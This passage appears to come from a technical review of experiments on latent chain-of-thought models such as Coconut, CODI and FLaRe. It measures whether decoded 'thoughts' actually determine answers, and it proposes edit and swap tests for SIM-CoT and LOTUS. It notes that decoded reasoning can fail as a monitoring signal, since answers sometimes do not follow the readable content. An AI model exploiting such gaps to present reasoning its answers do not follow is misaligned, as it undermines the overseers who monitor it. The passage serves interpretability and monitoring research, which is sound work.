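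The twin test ranks CODI well above Coconut, but removing the thoughts reverses the ranking. In Aswal and colleagues' experiments, removal lowered arithmetic accuracy by 28 points in Coconut and 16 in CODI. In Li and colleagues' experiments, zeroing a thought generally changed more answers in Coconut than in CODI. This may be because removal and zeroing measure how much a model is disrupted when its usual vectors are missing, while the twin test measures whether the content of those vectors determines the answer. Missing vectors can disrupt a model even if it doesn't use their content, as in the chess experiment. The twin test is therefore more relevant to whether decoded text explains an answer.

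Ouali and colleagues also replaced FLaRe's thoughts in other ways and measured accuracy on the full test set:

| What the model receives with the question | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own thought | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| The average thought | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| No thought | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| The thought from another question | 5.9% | 21.6% |

The average thought contains no information about the question, yet the model scores about 7 to 8 points higher with it than with no thought. That much of the drop in accuracy from removing the thought is therefore due to the unfamiliar input. Only the rest of the drop, 8 points after stage 1 and 12 after stage 2, measures what the thought's specific content contributes.

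A thought's content has a much larger effect when it is wrong. A thought from another question lowers stage 1 accuracy to 5.9%, below the 40.6% the model reaches with no thought. So FLaRe can solve many problems from the question alone but tends to follow a thought when given one. That tendency matters more for monitoring than whether the thought was necessary, because monitoring is meant to show how the model reached its answer.

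### Better readings and less following after stage 2

Stage 2 makes FLaRe's thoughts easier to read but makes its answers less dependent on them, at least by the twin test. After Stage 2, the decoded thought contains all the intermediate results in order for 48.6% of problems, up from 46.0%. The share of answers that follow an inserted thought falls from 39.7% to 37.3%. When the model can solve both questions, that share falls from 91.4% to 76.1%. A better reading score is therefore not evidence that the answer depends more on what the decoder reads.

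Ouali and colleagues say that the model relies a little more on the question after self-training. Two of their results support this. The model keeps the original answer more often (15.0% instead of 8.7%), and it does much better when given another question's thought (21.6% instead of 5.9%). But its accuracy without a thought drops slightly, so it hasn't become better at solving problems from the question alone. The advantage of its own thoughts over the average thought also grows.

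A more specific explanation also fits all of these numbers, which is that the model gives the question more weight when the thought conflicts with it. Stage 2 encourages this because the answer loss rewards disregarding a generated thought whenever that thought is wrong. On ordinary problems the thought and the question agree, so the model can keep using the thought. The twin test creates a conflict on every pair, so it may understate how much the model normally relies on its thoughts.

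When the changed number alters an intermediate result, the answer follows the twin in 44.1% of cases both after stage 1 and after stage 2. The overall fall must therefore come from pairs where the changed number affects only the final result. Suppose the twin of Ann's question asks about 5 years instead of 3. Its thought contains the steps 9\*2=18 and 18+5=23. A model that takes the 18 from this thought and the 3 from the question will answer 21. This counts as keeping the original answer, although the model used the thought for everything except the last step. If stage 2 makes the model do more of the last step itself, its answers will follow the twin less often even though it still relies on the intermediate results.

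The fall from 91.4% to 76.1% may also come partly from the choice of pairs, because each model has its own set of pairs that it can solve. To settle this, the researchers could compare the two stages on the pairs that both solve, separately for early and final steps.

None of these explanations is reassuring for someone who monitors the decoded text. If the model disregards a wrong thought and answers from the question, it becomes more accurate, but the decoded text becomes less reliable because it describes reasoning that the answer didn't follow.

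### Decoded values in the twin test

Ouali and colleagues combined the twin test with decoding. For pairs where the edit changes an intermediate result, they checked whether the inserted thought decodes to the twin's values and whether the model then gives the twin's answer. They read FLaRe's thoughts with its decoder and the other models' thoughts with the LM head. The last column is the third divided by the first.

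| Model | Twin's values readable | Answer follows the twin | Both | Follows when the values are readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% | 65% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 14% |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% | 50% |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 51% |

Coconut comes close to a pure parallel summary. Its thoughts show the twin's values in 45% of pairs, but the answer follows the twin in only one in seven of those. CODI's answer follows the twin in 40% of pairs, but in most of those the LM head doesn't show the twin's values, so CODI must be using content that this way of reading misses.

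In FLaRe, the thoughts' readable content and their influence on the answer coincide much more often. When the answer follows the twin, the decoded text shows the twin's values more than 90% of the time, but it shows them in 81% of all pairs anyway. If the decoded text and the answer were unrelated, both would match the twin in about 36% of pairs. The actual figures are 40.5% and 41.8%, so the two are connected, but most of the overlap would occur even if they weren't.

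In the other direction, the decoded values predict the answer poorly. In about 40% of pairs, FLaRe's text shows a value from the twin but the answer isn't the twin's. Ouali and colleagues explain that the twin's thought usually goes wrong after that value, so the answer is neither the twin's nor the original. In those cases the text may still correctly describe the start of the reasoning.

The twin test also replaces the whole thought, including any part that the decoder doesn't read. It can therefore identify a model that answers from the question, but not one that answers from the unread part of the thought. In that case, the text and the answer would both change to match the twin, even though neither depends on the other.

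### Editing a thought until its decoded step changes

None of these experiments tests SIM-CoT, SELR or LOTUS-aux. We can't assume the results for Coconut and CODI apply to them, because a decoding loss changes the thoughts themselves. Some earlier work recommends stronger supervision to make models use their thoughts, but Aswal and colleagues warn that greater dependence on thoughts wouldn't by itself make those thoughts faithful reasoning. The decoders in these methods allow a more precise test, in which an experimenter changes one decoded step and sees what follows.

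In SIM-CoT, the second thought of the watermelon problem, z₂, decodes to 120−36=84. An experimenter can keep all the weights fixed and search for a small change δ that makes the decoder write a different step s′, such as 120−20=100:

minimise −log p(s′ | z₂ + δ) + λ‖δ‖²

The first term makes the new step likely, and the second keeps the change small. The reasoner then continues from the edited thought and produces the later thoughts and the answer. If it uses the decoded content, the third step should become 3/4×100=75 and the answer 25. Other outcomes would point to other ways of reaching the answer:

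| Third decoded step | Answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4×100=75 | 25 | The later thoughts and the answer use the edited content |
| 3/4×100=75 | 21 | The decoded steps depend on one another, but the answer doesn't depend on them |
| 3/4×84=63 | 25 | The answer uses the edited thought without going through the next one |
| 3/4×84=63 | 21 | The edit changed only what the decoder reads |
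| Something else | Something else | The edit damaged the computation |

The basic control is to apply random edits of the same length ‖δ‖ in many directions. If these also change the answer often, a changed answer is weak evidence. The useful measure is how much more often the targeted edit produces exactly 25 than the random edits do.

Random edits aren't a sufficient control because most random directions barely affect the model, as Aswal and colleagues found when they deleted some. A harder test would use several targets. Changing the thought to 120−40=80 should lead to the answer 20, and changing it to 120−20=100 should lead to 25. General damage could not produce the predicted answer for each target.

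The search could also exploit a quirk of the decoder. Gradient methods are good at finding tiny changes that alter a network's output without altering anything meaningful. Such an edit would change the decoded text but leave the answer at 21, even in a model that uses its decoded content. Training a second decoder on the same thoughts would help, because an edit that changes the content should change both decoders' outputs.

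Another difficulty is that SIM-CoT's decoder can do the subtraction itself, so the search may change the 36 in z₂ but leave a stored 84 untouched. An answer of 21 would then show that the text doesn't report the number the model uses, but not that the model ignores z₂. LOTUS is easier to test here because its LM head reads the result from a separate vector, which an experimenter can edit directly.

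A partial swap would avoid searching for an artificial edit. The experimenter takes the second thought from a twin problem in which the step is 120−20=100, and copies over only the directions to which the decoder is most sensitive. If the columns of B are those directions, the new thought is

z₂′ = z₂ + BBᵀ(z₂,twin − z₂)

The reverse swap copies everything except those directions. If the answer follows the first swap, the model uses what the decoder reads. If it follows only the reverse swap, the model answers from another part of the thought. The method builds the subspace as Aswal and colleagues did, but uses the gradient of the decoding loss instead of the answer loss. It would work less well if a fixed set of directions can't capture how the decoder reads the thought.

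Which vectors to edit, and when, depends on the method. SELR's final arithmetic stage decodes six thoughts together, so the search may have to change several of them to change one step. LOTUS-aux decodes each block in a different round, so an experimenter can edit a block in its own round and let the remaining rounds run. LOTUS applies its decoding loss to the vectors after the last round, when an edit can no longer affect the other steps. An edit in an earlier round could affect them, but the model recomputes every block in each round and might undo the change.

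The question still contains the 120 melons and the 30%, so a model that ignores conflicting thoughts, as FLaRe may do after stage 2, could answer 21 even though it normally uses z₂. The test is most informative on problems that the model solves with its own thoughts but not with average ones, because the question alone isn't enough to solve them.
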